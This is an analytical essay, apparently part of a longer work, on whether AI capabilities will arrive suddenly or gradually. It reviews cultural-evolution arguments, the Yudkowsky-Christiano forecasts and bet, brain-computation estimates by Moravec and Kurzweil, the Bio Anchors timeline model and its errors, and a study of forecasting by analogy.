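The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that accumulated culture explains human success. He argues that individual humans are not clever enough to survive in most of the places where humans live. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied the Yandruwandha in eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently left out steps that made it safe. Both died, probably in part because the fern destroyed the vitamin B1 in their bodies. A companion, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha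 took him in.

Experiments also suggest that learning from others is the main human advantage. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, both groups scored 68 percent. On social problems, such as copying a demonstrated solution, the children scored 74 percent and the chimpanzees 36 percent.

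A small improvement in copying can make a great difference to how long a skill survives. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to show this. If each learner passes a skill on correctly with a certain probability, then

average number of people in the chain = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of copying correctly)

The chain averages 2 people if the chance of copying a skill successfully is 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. The same formula gives the neutron count in a pile below critical mass. Skills start to accumulate when they last long enough for someone to improve them, so gradual improvements in copying could suddenly increase what a group knew.

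Chimpanzees have this ability to some degree. In a 2024 study at a sanctuary in Zambia, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to solve it, and 14 others learned from those two. But chimpanzee skills rarely build on one another over generations.

Individual brains matter as well as culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son. Gua never learned to speak, although the boy began to imitate her calls. A large group does not always think better than one person, either. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* cites a 1999 chess game in which Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. Henrich's own theory gives the brain a role, because useful knowledge favored people who could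 learn more of it, and larger brains then allowed more knowledge to accumulate.

The history is therefore less sudden than the argument from chimpanzees implies. Brains grew gradually for millions of years, and the big jump in technology came long after they reached their present size. Yudkowsky can reply that a few hundred thousand years is still very fast for evolution, and that chimpanzees have had just as long. That is fair, but it means the jump was in what a group of minds can accumulate rather than in the individual mind. Whether AI can repeat that jump depends on whether it is held back in the way our ancestors were.

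### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the leap happened because evolution was not selecting for it. He points out that natural selection rewarded chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing in a forest, not for science or technology. Humans might dominate the world as a group, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Evolution also cannot look ahead. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years.

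AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness at every stage. If general ability is valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get some of it early. Christiano argues more broadly that a slightly worse version of any technology is easier to build, so somebody builds that version first, and it already has a large effect. He considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception in history.

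Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) agree that evolution was not optimizing for technology. But Yudkowsky argues that the main lesson is that brains shaped by chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals still turned out to be capable of nuclear physics. He infers that some small additions to a mind must make it far more general, whether or not anyone is looking for them. He accuses Christiano of treating smooth progress as the default and explaining away each exception.

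He also denies that a nearly complete version of something usually has nearly the full effect. No earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, he says, and no forerunner of Bitcoin handled a tenth of its transactions. These are good examples of markets in which one winner takes nearly everything, but they are weaker evidence about abilities, because online shops before Amazon could already sell books well.

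Developers might also overlook a simple improvement for a long time, as evolution did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which many researchers abandoned after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. Developers choose only the broad design of a neural network, and training determines the rest, so they may not notice what is missing or may be unable to specify it. A late discovery could have a larger effect than an early one. If an insight doubles what a given amount of computation can achieve, its benefit is a hundred times greater once developers have a hundred times as much computation.

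The essay puts the chance that developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change at 30 percent. One reader thought this was the right question, since the existence of humans shows that simple changes to apes were available. But the reader doubted that the answer reveals much about how suddenly AI will advance.

The reasoning models of 2024 are the best test so far. By 2022 researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Training models at length to do this was a fairly simple idea with a large benefit, but developers were slow to exploit it, and about two years passed before a company released a model trained this way. The improvement brought a small jump and then faster growth on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is closer to Christiano's expectation than to Yudkowsky's.

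Making AI models larger has not produced a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans either. The increase in size from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was equal to more than four triplings. Yudkowsky noted that many abilities seemed to appear at once in GPT-3, but the increase did not turn a system that could do almost nothing into one that could do almost anything. In 2021 he conceded that the method used to train such models produces broad but shallow ability, and that this follows Christiano's path somewhat more than evolution did.

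Another difference between evolution and AI development is a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. An animal has to manage every part of its life to survive, whereas people can do the tasks that an unfinished AI can't. For example, a model that writes good code but can't plan a project is still worth paying for, because a person can do the planning.

### Learning that dies with the learner

AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a different explanation of the human leap in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He starts from the fact that animals learn a great deal during their lives and lose nearly all of it when they die. Only genes reliably reach the next generation, and genes change slowly.

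Suppose a brain makes two small adjustments to itself every second. Over a generation of 20 years, it makes

2 × 20 × 31.6 million = about 1.26 billion adjustments

while evolution makes one. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, knowledge still accumulates more than 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it. In Pope's account, human brains did not suddenly become much better. Their owners found a way around an enormous waste that had gone on for as long as brains had existed.

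Yudkowsky had noticed the same waste, writing in a June 2008 post that a cat's brain learns throughout its life but what it learns is lost when the cat dies. He took the escape from this limit as a sign of how much can change when a process starts to build on itself. Pope draws the opposite conclusion, because AI developers never had the limit. They put most of their computation into a single large training run and keep the result.

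Developers do usually start each new model from scratch, which looks wasteful, but Pope replies that new models use so much more computation that the loss is small. If each model uses four times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used

¼ + ¹⁄₁₆ + ¹⁄₆₄ + … = ⅓

as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would therefore add at most a third, compared with the factor of 100,000 that culture gave to humans.

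Byrnes thinks Pope explains only part of what culture does. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he divides progress into three activities: producing and sharing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. He argued that language models already shared ideas as well as people do, but that they could not reliably tell good ideas from bad in fields without an automatic check and did not permanently absorb what they worked out. Human mathematicians, by contrast, had built their subject without a computer to check proofs. An AI that gained all three abilities could go far beyond existing knowledge, so the leap might still lie ahead.

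When Byrnes wrote, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. It has since proved many, which shows that models can produce and select good ideas in mathematics. Fewer than half of OpenAI's October results came with a complete formal proof that a computer could check, so the models also succeeded on problems without one. Still, success in a field where results are so easy to check is weak evidence of good judgment in law or business.

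Models still fall short most clearly in building on earlier work. A model that spends a day on a problem usually keeps nothing from it unless someone saves notes or uses the work to train a successor. In this respect, today's models resemble Yudkowsky's cat more than Pope acknowledges. If developers found a good way for models to retain what they learn as they work, progress could speed up noticeably. But the gain should be far smaller than the one our ancestors made, because models already start with most of what humanity has written down.

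Pope names two ways fast progress could still happen. AI could do much of the research on AI, or it could gather its own training data, for instance by running biology experiments. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human leap, and easier to study in advance because weaker versions already exist. Using AI for AI research has since become important at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a sudden jump remains possible even though his argument rules out evolution as evidence for one.

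### The forecasts of Yudkowsky and Christiano

Yudkowsky and Christiano turned their dispute into forecasts about the economy. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth to continue until an AI suddenly ended the world. He thought regulation and slow institutions would keep weaker AI, however impressive, from having much effect on output.

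Christiano's forecast fits the historical record well. Kokotajlo searched for times when world output doubled quickly without first doubling over a period four times as long. One near miss came after 1300, when output doubled within 300 years but had not doubled in the previous 1,200. Kokotajlo did not count it, because output had doubled within a 1,200-year period ending a century earlier and then fallen.

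The forecast is less certain for AI, even if AI improves without a jump. In a later comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers a world in which AI can completely replace people, so total output is human output plus AI output. The result depends on how fast AI output grows. In the table, human output stays at 1.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output at the start of the first year in which total output doubles | Growth of total output over the previous four years |
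|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2 | 2.9 times |
| 3 times | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 0.125 | 1.1 times |

Christiano's forecast comes true if AI output triples each year or grows more slowly, and fails if it grows much faster. If AI output exactly triples each year, total output grows by a factor of just under 2 over four years, but ordinary human growth would push it over 2. He thought AI output was already more than tripling each year. But he expected several things to slow it down, above all that people and AI produce more together than separately. He first put the chance that he was wrong at 30 percent, then raised it to between 40 and 50 percent.

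As of late 2026, both forecasts about the economy are unresolved. At 3 percent a year, world output grows by less than 13 percent in four years. Yudkowsky was right that AI could become very capable without visibly changing this growth rate, although many people who expected little from AI would have said the same. Christiano was right that weaker AI would become a large industry well before superintelligence. He said that his forecast would be very likely to succeed if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, but that revenue in the tens or hundreds of billions, where it is now, would leave the question open.

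They also found something they could settle sooner. In November 2021 they gave probabilities that an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky said more than 16 percent and Christiano less than 8. Christiano published the terms in February 2022, with one "bit" of credit at stake and no money. A bit is the evidence needed to double the odds in favor of one view, and here

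log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Yudkowsky won, though both men had considered the outcome unlikely. Someone who had thought the two equally reliable should then have put the odds at two to one in Yudkowsky's favor, which is a modest change.

Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, and under his rules this didn't happen. Neither of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved the sixth problem in 2024, which only five contestants did, but his rules counted the third problem as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra. AlphaProof did not solve the third problem. It also took up to three days on problems that contestants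 must finish in hours.

The high score in 2025 that won Yudkowsky the bet was evidence that AI was advancing faster than Christiano expected. That can happen with or without a jump, so the win does not show that Yudkowsky was right about chimpanzees and humans. The wave of solved problems in 2026 fits Yudkowsky's view better, since small improvements in ability led to a very large change in results. Yet earlier successes had suggested it was coming, and companies sold the weaker models in the meantime, as Christiano had predicted.

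Soares's version has less support so far. He expected AI to improve suddenly in fields far from its training, but models have improved most in programming and mathematics, where developers concentrated their training.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to about 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady growth of models. By his later comment, two years before the medal, his probability had already risen most of the way to 50 percent. However, he was thinking mainly of cases close to the boundary between his two kinds of doubling. His probability of a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky described had fallen below 10 percent.

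## The brain as a computer

If human intelligence comes mostly from having a larger version of an ordinary primate brain, as the neuron counts suggest, a forecaster can try to predict when AI will arrive from size alone. The forecaster estimates how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extends the trend in computing power until machines reach that number. In Kokotajlo's comparison with flight, this number is a benchmark for computers, as bird muscle was for airplane engines.

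### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method for three decades. In the 1970s he worked on robot vision at Stanford, where the lab's computer took hours to match the views from a robot's two eyes. The lab's founder, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and lacked only the right programs. Moravec concluded that the computers were about a million times too slow.

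His best-known estimate, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), starts from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Researchers know roughly what the retina does and have written programs that do something similar. It checks a million points for edges and movement about ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so

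operations per second = 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, Moravec had started from the same figure for the retina and arrived at 10¹³. The tenfold difference came from a reasonable change of method. As Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger.

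Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Kasparov. When playing chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10¹² operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, so a brain estimate ten times higher would have passed the same check if Moravec had guessed a three-hundredth instead.

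Moravec's forecasts moved later over time. In the preface to his 1998 book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalls that in 1978 he thought a crash program might succeed in as little as ten years. In 1988 he expected humanlike performance from $10,000 computers in forty years, and in 1998 he still expected it in forty years, but from $1,000 computers. He thought the hardware for the 1998 forecast would be on sale in the 2020s, which left another decade or so for the software.

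Moravec predicted a supercomputer with the brain's power for 2010 and humanlike machines for about 2028. Yudkowsky and Alexander both mistakenly give 2010 as his date for human-level AI. Moravec later explained the gap between his two dates by saying that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars just to imitate one person.

### Kurzweil's curve

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone to popularize the method. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), titled *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. This is enough to imitate what each region does. Simulating the details of every neuron would take far more:

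10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 10² signals per second × 10³ calculations = 10¹⁹

Kurzweil thought that computing power was growing exponentially and that the growth rate was rising too. He wrote in Scientific American that speed per dollar had doubled every three years until 1950, then every two, and was by then doubling every year. The curve in his book is

log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

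Kurzweil's projection reaches 16, his figure for the brain, in 2023. He knew that hardware would not be enough. In *The Singularity*, an Edge interview, he called the software the more controversial part. He expected engineers to get much of it by studying how the brain works.

Kurzweil also extended the curve for decades past the point where machines would match people. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk around 2004 why chips would still improve on the old schedule if computers could think thousands of times faster than engineers. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep them on it. Yudkowsky objected that human thought had produced the trend, so nobody should expect it to continue unchanged once machines did the thinking.

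### How the dates turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second by about 2010 | Correct, but several years too late |
| Moravec, 1988 | Humanlike performance from a $10,000 computer in about 2028 | Not yet due |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly correct |
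| Moravec, 1998 | Home vacuum robots by 2005 | Correct |
| Moravec, 1998 | Capable multipurpose robots by 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 around 2023 | Wrong by a factor of about 100 |
| Kurzweil | A simulation of the entire human brain by 2025 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine that passes a Turing test by 2029 | Met early for short conversations |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A "singularity" in about 2045 | Not yet due |

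The date for simulating a brain comes from a list of Kurzweil's predictions in Computerwoche, a German computer magazine. The last two are in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which concludes that he based the 2045 date largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much computation would be enough to transform society.

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ operations per second and cost about $6 million. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card that does roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second at standard precision and costs $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1998 money. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for that year. The card is faster at the low precision that many AI models can use, but still falls short of 10¹⁶.

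Neither machine became intelligent when it reached the target, because matching the brain's speed leaves out the cost of training. A large language model shows how much this matters. The biggest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and does about two operations with each of them for every token. At 50 tokens a second, that is

405 × 10⁹ × 2 × 50 = 4 × 10¹³ operations per second

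which falls between Moravec's two figures for the brain. Training the model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A computer doing 10¹⁴ a second would need 12,000 years.

By 1998 Moravec had foreseen that companies would train programs on large computers and copy the results into cheap robots. He suggested that the training computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. This greatly underestimated the computing power needed, since Llama would have taken 12 years to train at that speed.

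### Whether the brain has to be a computer

The neuroscientist Romain Brette, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (2026), argues that the brain is not literally a computer, since nobody can program it. Programming means giving a system instructions so that it does what the programmer wants. Evolution doesn't program the brain, because it has no goal and doesn't set the strength of individual connections between neurons, which the genome doesn't map. Learning isn't programming either. A cat's brain changes as the cat learns, but the cat can't reprogram itself to play chess.

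Brette argues that networks of simple artificial neurons can carry out any logical function only if somebody sets the connections, and that a heap of transistors could do the same if somebody wired it up. In a model, the researcher decides which quantities are fixed settings and which change as the model runs. The brain has no such division because its connections change as it works.

This objection does not undermine the forecasts. Moravec had to assume only that some amount of machine computation would do the brain's job. Engineers can similarly estimate how much computing they need to simulate a river's flow, even though a river isn't programmable. Brette treats whether the brain computes as a separate question from whether it is a computer.

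The objection is a bigger problem for the precision of the estimates. A chip has a definite number of operations per second because its designers decided what counts as an operation, but for the brain, researchers have to choose which events to count. Kurzweil's two figures, one based on what brain regions do and the other on what neurons do, differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Biological Anchors

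The most careful forecast of this type is a 2020 report known as Bio Anchors. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. It estimates when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that a simple count gives a figure in the middle of this range. The brain has up to 10¹⁵ connections, each carries about one signal a second, and each signal counts as about one operation. Human designs are often less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many operations per second, or 10¹⁶.

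Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, then estimates the model's size. Existing neural networks suggested about 30 operations per second for each parameter, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has connections. Larger models need more training examples, so the cost of training is

training operations = operations per second × horizon in seconds × number of examples

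The horizon is how much experience, in human time, it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It might be minutes or less for a customer service call, but years for running a company. If the horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the calculation and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

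She also made three estimates, or anchors, that avoid part of this reasoning. One counts the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. Another counts all the computation by every nervous system in the history of evolution:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ operations per second = 10⁴¹

This treats every animal as a tiny worm, on the grounds that worms are so numerous that the rest hardly affect the total. The third assumes that a model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Epoch AI lists the results:

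| Anchor | Middle estimate of training operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15–20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 15–20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

(Epoch AI and Alexander disagree about whether the shortest or the longest horizon had the 20 percent.)

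The raw figure for a lifetime, meaning the operations a human brain performs in growing up, is only about 10²⁴. Cotra raised it partly because it implied that AI nearly as large as existing systems should already have been transformative. The adjustment was sensible, since Google trained its PaLM model in 2022 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the raw figure, and PaLM was far from human-level.

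Finally, Cotra estimated when anyone could afford the computation. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so 10³³ operations would have cost $10 quadrillion. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. In the combined forecast, the probability of transformative AI was 8 percent before 2030 and 50 percent by 2052.

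### A gap of twelve powers of ten

Developers trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ operations. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, the gap is 12 powers of ten. Growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, closes the gap in

years = powers of ten ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

| Target | Powers of ten above GPT-3 | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
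|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, 10²⁸ | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Genome, 10³³ | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| 10³⁵ | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Longest horizon, 10³⁷ | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 18 | 32 | 17 |

Tripling the growth rate brings the date for reaching the 10³⁵ target forward by ten years, while cutting the target a hundredfold brings it forward by less than four. At the faster rate, even the very large figure for evolution could be reached by 2037, if growth lasts that long.

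The full model uses probabilities for every anchor and lets growth slow as spending and chips approach their limits. The halving and doubling times Cotra assumed for the years after 2025 together imply growth of only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, the 12 powers of ten take 31 years, ending very near the 2052 date.

Growth turned out to be much faster. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes how John Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements in 2025. Crox was reviewing Davidson's later version of the model, which added the effect of AI on research and moved the middle date from 2053 to 2043. Most of his criticisms also apply to the original. Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices, so they roughly predicted the boom in data centers. They did not account for training runs getting longer. Their serious mistake was to put algorithmic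 progress at about 30 percent a year, when Epoch AI measured about 200 percent.

The forecast was for total growth of 3.6 times a year, including 1.3 times from better algorithms, which implies 2.8 times from raw computation. Raw computation actually grew 3.6 times a year (the match with the forecast total is a coincidence) and algorithms contributed 3.0 times, for a total of 10.7 times (10.8 if calculated from the rounded figures). On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date for AGI moved to 2030.

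Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part. She relied on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that by 2019 programs could match AlexNet's accuracy with a forty-fourth of the computation, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She assumed a lower rate because researchers can improve faster on one narrow, well-defined test than on everything a transformative model would have to do. But this adjustment explains only part of the forecast's error, since closing the gap would have taken 18 years even at 70 percent a year.

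The measured speed of software progress also depends on how hard the task is. Christiano compared a modern chess program with the one that won the 1995 computer championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But software matters far more for playing at the 2015 level, because the 1995 program can hardly reach that level on any computer. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, while the performance of the best language models is a hard one. For the same reason, 200 percent may be the wrong figure for whatever abilities AI still lacks.

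David Schneider-Joseph found a different weakness, which Alexander quoted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how far human designs fall short of nature by comparing, for example, dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the AI methods of 2020, and would have given almost the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the figure has to be specific to 2020, because the model reduces the requirement every year after that as algorithms improve. At 30 percent a year, twenty years of progress cuts the requirement about 190-fold, so someone who had used the same comparisons in 2000 would have got a forecast about four years earlier. At 200 percent a year, the inconsistency would be enormous. Alexander wondered whether everyone had missed this.

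### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a long imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation in completely different ways too, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how it differs.

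He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He adds that the Bio Anchors forecast was likely to be too late, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for methods that need less computing power, rather than spending thirty years making the same approach slightly more efficient.

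He applied Cotra's rate to the past to show that algorithms don't improve at one steady rate. It implied that a program using the methods of 2006 could have played Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which hardly anyone believes. The AI researcher Mark Xu replied that each method improves with more computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point. If so, hardware still drives most of the progress, but only as long as researchers keep finding suitable methods.

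Alexander made the same objection in 2022 with a joke about ships. In it, a Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as large as the moon. The *Great Eastern* was about 200 meters long, ships double in length every 18 years, and the moon is 350 kilometers across (a deliberately rough figure). Reaching that size takes 10.8 doublings, which puts the first spaceship in 2052. The two forecasts differ because longer ships got no closer to space, while larger training runs have repeatedly produced more capable AI.

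Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, the observation that people always predict human-level AI will arrive in thirty years. Cotra's date was 32 years ahead. Moravec's forecasts fit the law fairly well, since they were forty years ahead in both 1988 and 1998, but Kurzweil kept much the same dates as they came closer. The forecaster Matthew Barnett fitted a line to predictions that AI Impacts had collected and found a weak pattern. When he left out dates after 2100, the pattern was stronger and the typical forecast was 25 years ahead. Yudkowsky included his own failed forecast from 1999 that AI would surpass people by 2020.

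Five years later, Alexander concludes that Bio Anchors had the right structure but got one number badly wrong. AI did improve mostly through more computation, and better methods did have the same effect as multiplying the computation available. He considers the reasoning models of 2024 a real change in the pace of progress, but too small to be the new paradigm that Yudkowsky seemed to expect. He says Yudkowsky was right that the forecast date was too late. He also thinks the strange anchors did little harm, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date.

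A critic of this review answered that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. Each earlier version of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training computation as the one before, but GPT-5 used only a few times as much as GPT-4, so its improvement came largely from other sources. The critic also rejected the argument that the anchors cancel, saying that when a method produces absurd figures at both ends, that is a reason to distrust the middle. The critic thought people should judge a forecast by whether it came true, and said that Cotra's forecast had not come true.

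The critic is right about the anchors. Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't correct a mistaken assumption that all the estimates share. GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because training reasoning models also takes a lot of computation, and one small increase in size does not show that size no longer matters. The corrected date of 2030 has not arrived, so Alexander can say only that the repaired model matches what well-informed people now expect. The 2052 forecast also looked reasonable in 2020 because it matched opinion at the time.

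Yudkowsky's claim that the method never works is also too strong. His first example of failure is a prediction of human-level AI by 2010, but Moravec did not give that date for human-level AI. Yudkowsky also declined to give a date of his own, and it was easier to be right about the direction of Cotra's error than to make a competing forecast. Still, Bio Anchors went wrong because of its estimate of the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could graph.

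### Idle hardware and sudden arrival

McCarthy and Moravec's disagreement at Stanford also bears on how suddenly AI would arrive. If the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, the world has been building up spare computing power ever since. Whoever finds the missing program could immediately run many copies of it on cheap machines at great speed. The Foresight Institute, which promotes research on future technologies, has asked whether AI's "secret sauce" will turn up when there is already so much spare hardware. If ability instead grows with computation, AI improves about as fast as researchers get better computers.

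Moravec expected computers to match human skills gradually. He compared computing power to water flooding a landscape of those skills, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. He was right that physical skills would be among the last that computers matched, but computers could hold a conversation well before they could do most research mathematics.

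He also described a period when AI research left most of the growth in computing power unused. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but a typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second because shrinking budgets were spread over more research groups. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 times the old level by 1998. Programs learned to read print, recognize speech and steer cars along highways. Both the extra power and these advances came over several years, so they support the link between computation and ability but don't show what would happen if unused power became available suddenly.

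AlexNet came closer to a sudden jump from unused computing power. Its designers trained it in 2012 on two gaming graphics cards that anyone could buy, and it was several years ahead of the trend. Companies then used up the spare capacity by spending more each year, which increased training computation faster than chips improved. The largest developers were soon buying chips as fast as they could get them. Developers later found a new use for existing chips in reasoning models, but the jump was small.

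By 2004, Virginia Tech's machine had reached Moravec's 1988 estimate of the computation needed to run a human mind, but no jump in AI followed. Training such a mind takes much more computation than was available then, and developers have been closing that gap in steps that outsiders can observe. So far, AI's general ability has grown with computation, much as Moravec expected, and idle hardware has caused only modest jumps.

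That could change if someone invents a way to learn that needs far less computing power. Byrnes's brain-like learner might need only one gaming chip, and millions of suitable chips are already installed. The success of large training runs is not evidence against such a method, because it shows only what today's methods need.

Even when models improve gradually, the number of copies in use can also jump suddenly, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Spread over three months, Llama's training comes to about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The same chips could in principle run about 120,000 copies of the finished model at 50 tokens a second each, though memory limits would lower the number. A company that trained the first model able to replace a skilled worker would therefore already own the hardware to run a very large number of copies.

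## Tests of forecasting by analogy

Szilard's chain reaction and Cotra's Bio Anchors were single forecasts, and a single forecast can succeed by luck or fail because of one bad number. To judge the method, a researcher needs many forecasts by analogy whose outcomes are known, and forecasts made another way for comparison. Kesten Green of Monash University and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School published such a test in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They searched the literature and appealed to mailing lists with more than 800 members for earlier evidence, but found almost none.

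### Eight conflicts

An earlier version, Green and Armstrong (2004), describes the method. They wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, each with three to six possible outcomes, and e-mailed them to experts on conflict and forecasting. Some experts picked the outcome they thought most likely. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, noted similarities and differences, rated each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast. They excluded eight responses from experts who had recognized the conflict.

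The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, from 106 unaided forecasts and 97 structured ones.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists' occupation of a gallery | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Athletes' demand for 55 percent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee's complaint about a downgraded job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
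| Manufacturer's investment in new technology | 33 | 36 | 38 |
| Supermarket's response to a new sales plan | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but eight is a small number. If the method made no difference, each gap could as easily have gone the other way, which allows 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Only 11 of these give structured analogies an average lead as large as the real one, so

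probability of so large a lead by luck = 11 ÷ 256 = 0.04

This counts only leads for structured analogies. Counting equally large leads for unaided judgment as well doubles the figure to about 0.09.

The two groups differed in more than their instructions. Of the 141 forecasts from experts who received the structured procedure, 44 came from people who could think of no analogy, and Green and Armstrong counted these as unaided. Grouping all the forecasts by the instructions the experts received reduces the advantage slightly, to roughly 42 percent against 31 percent.

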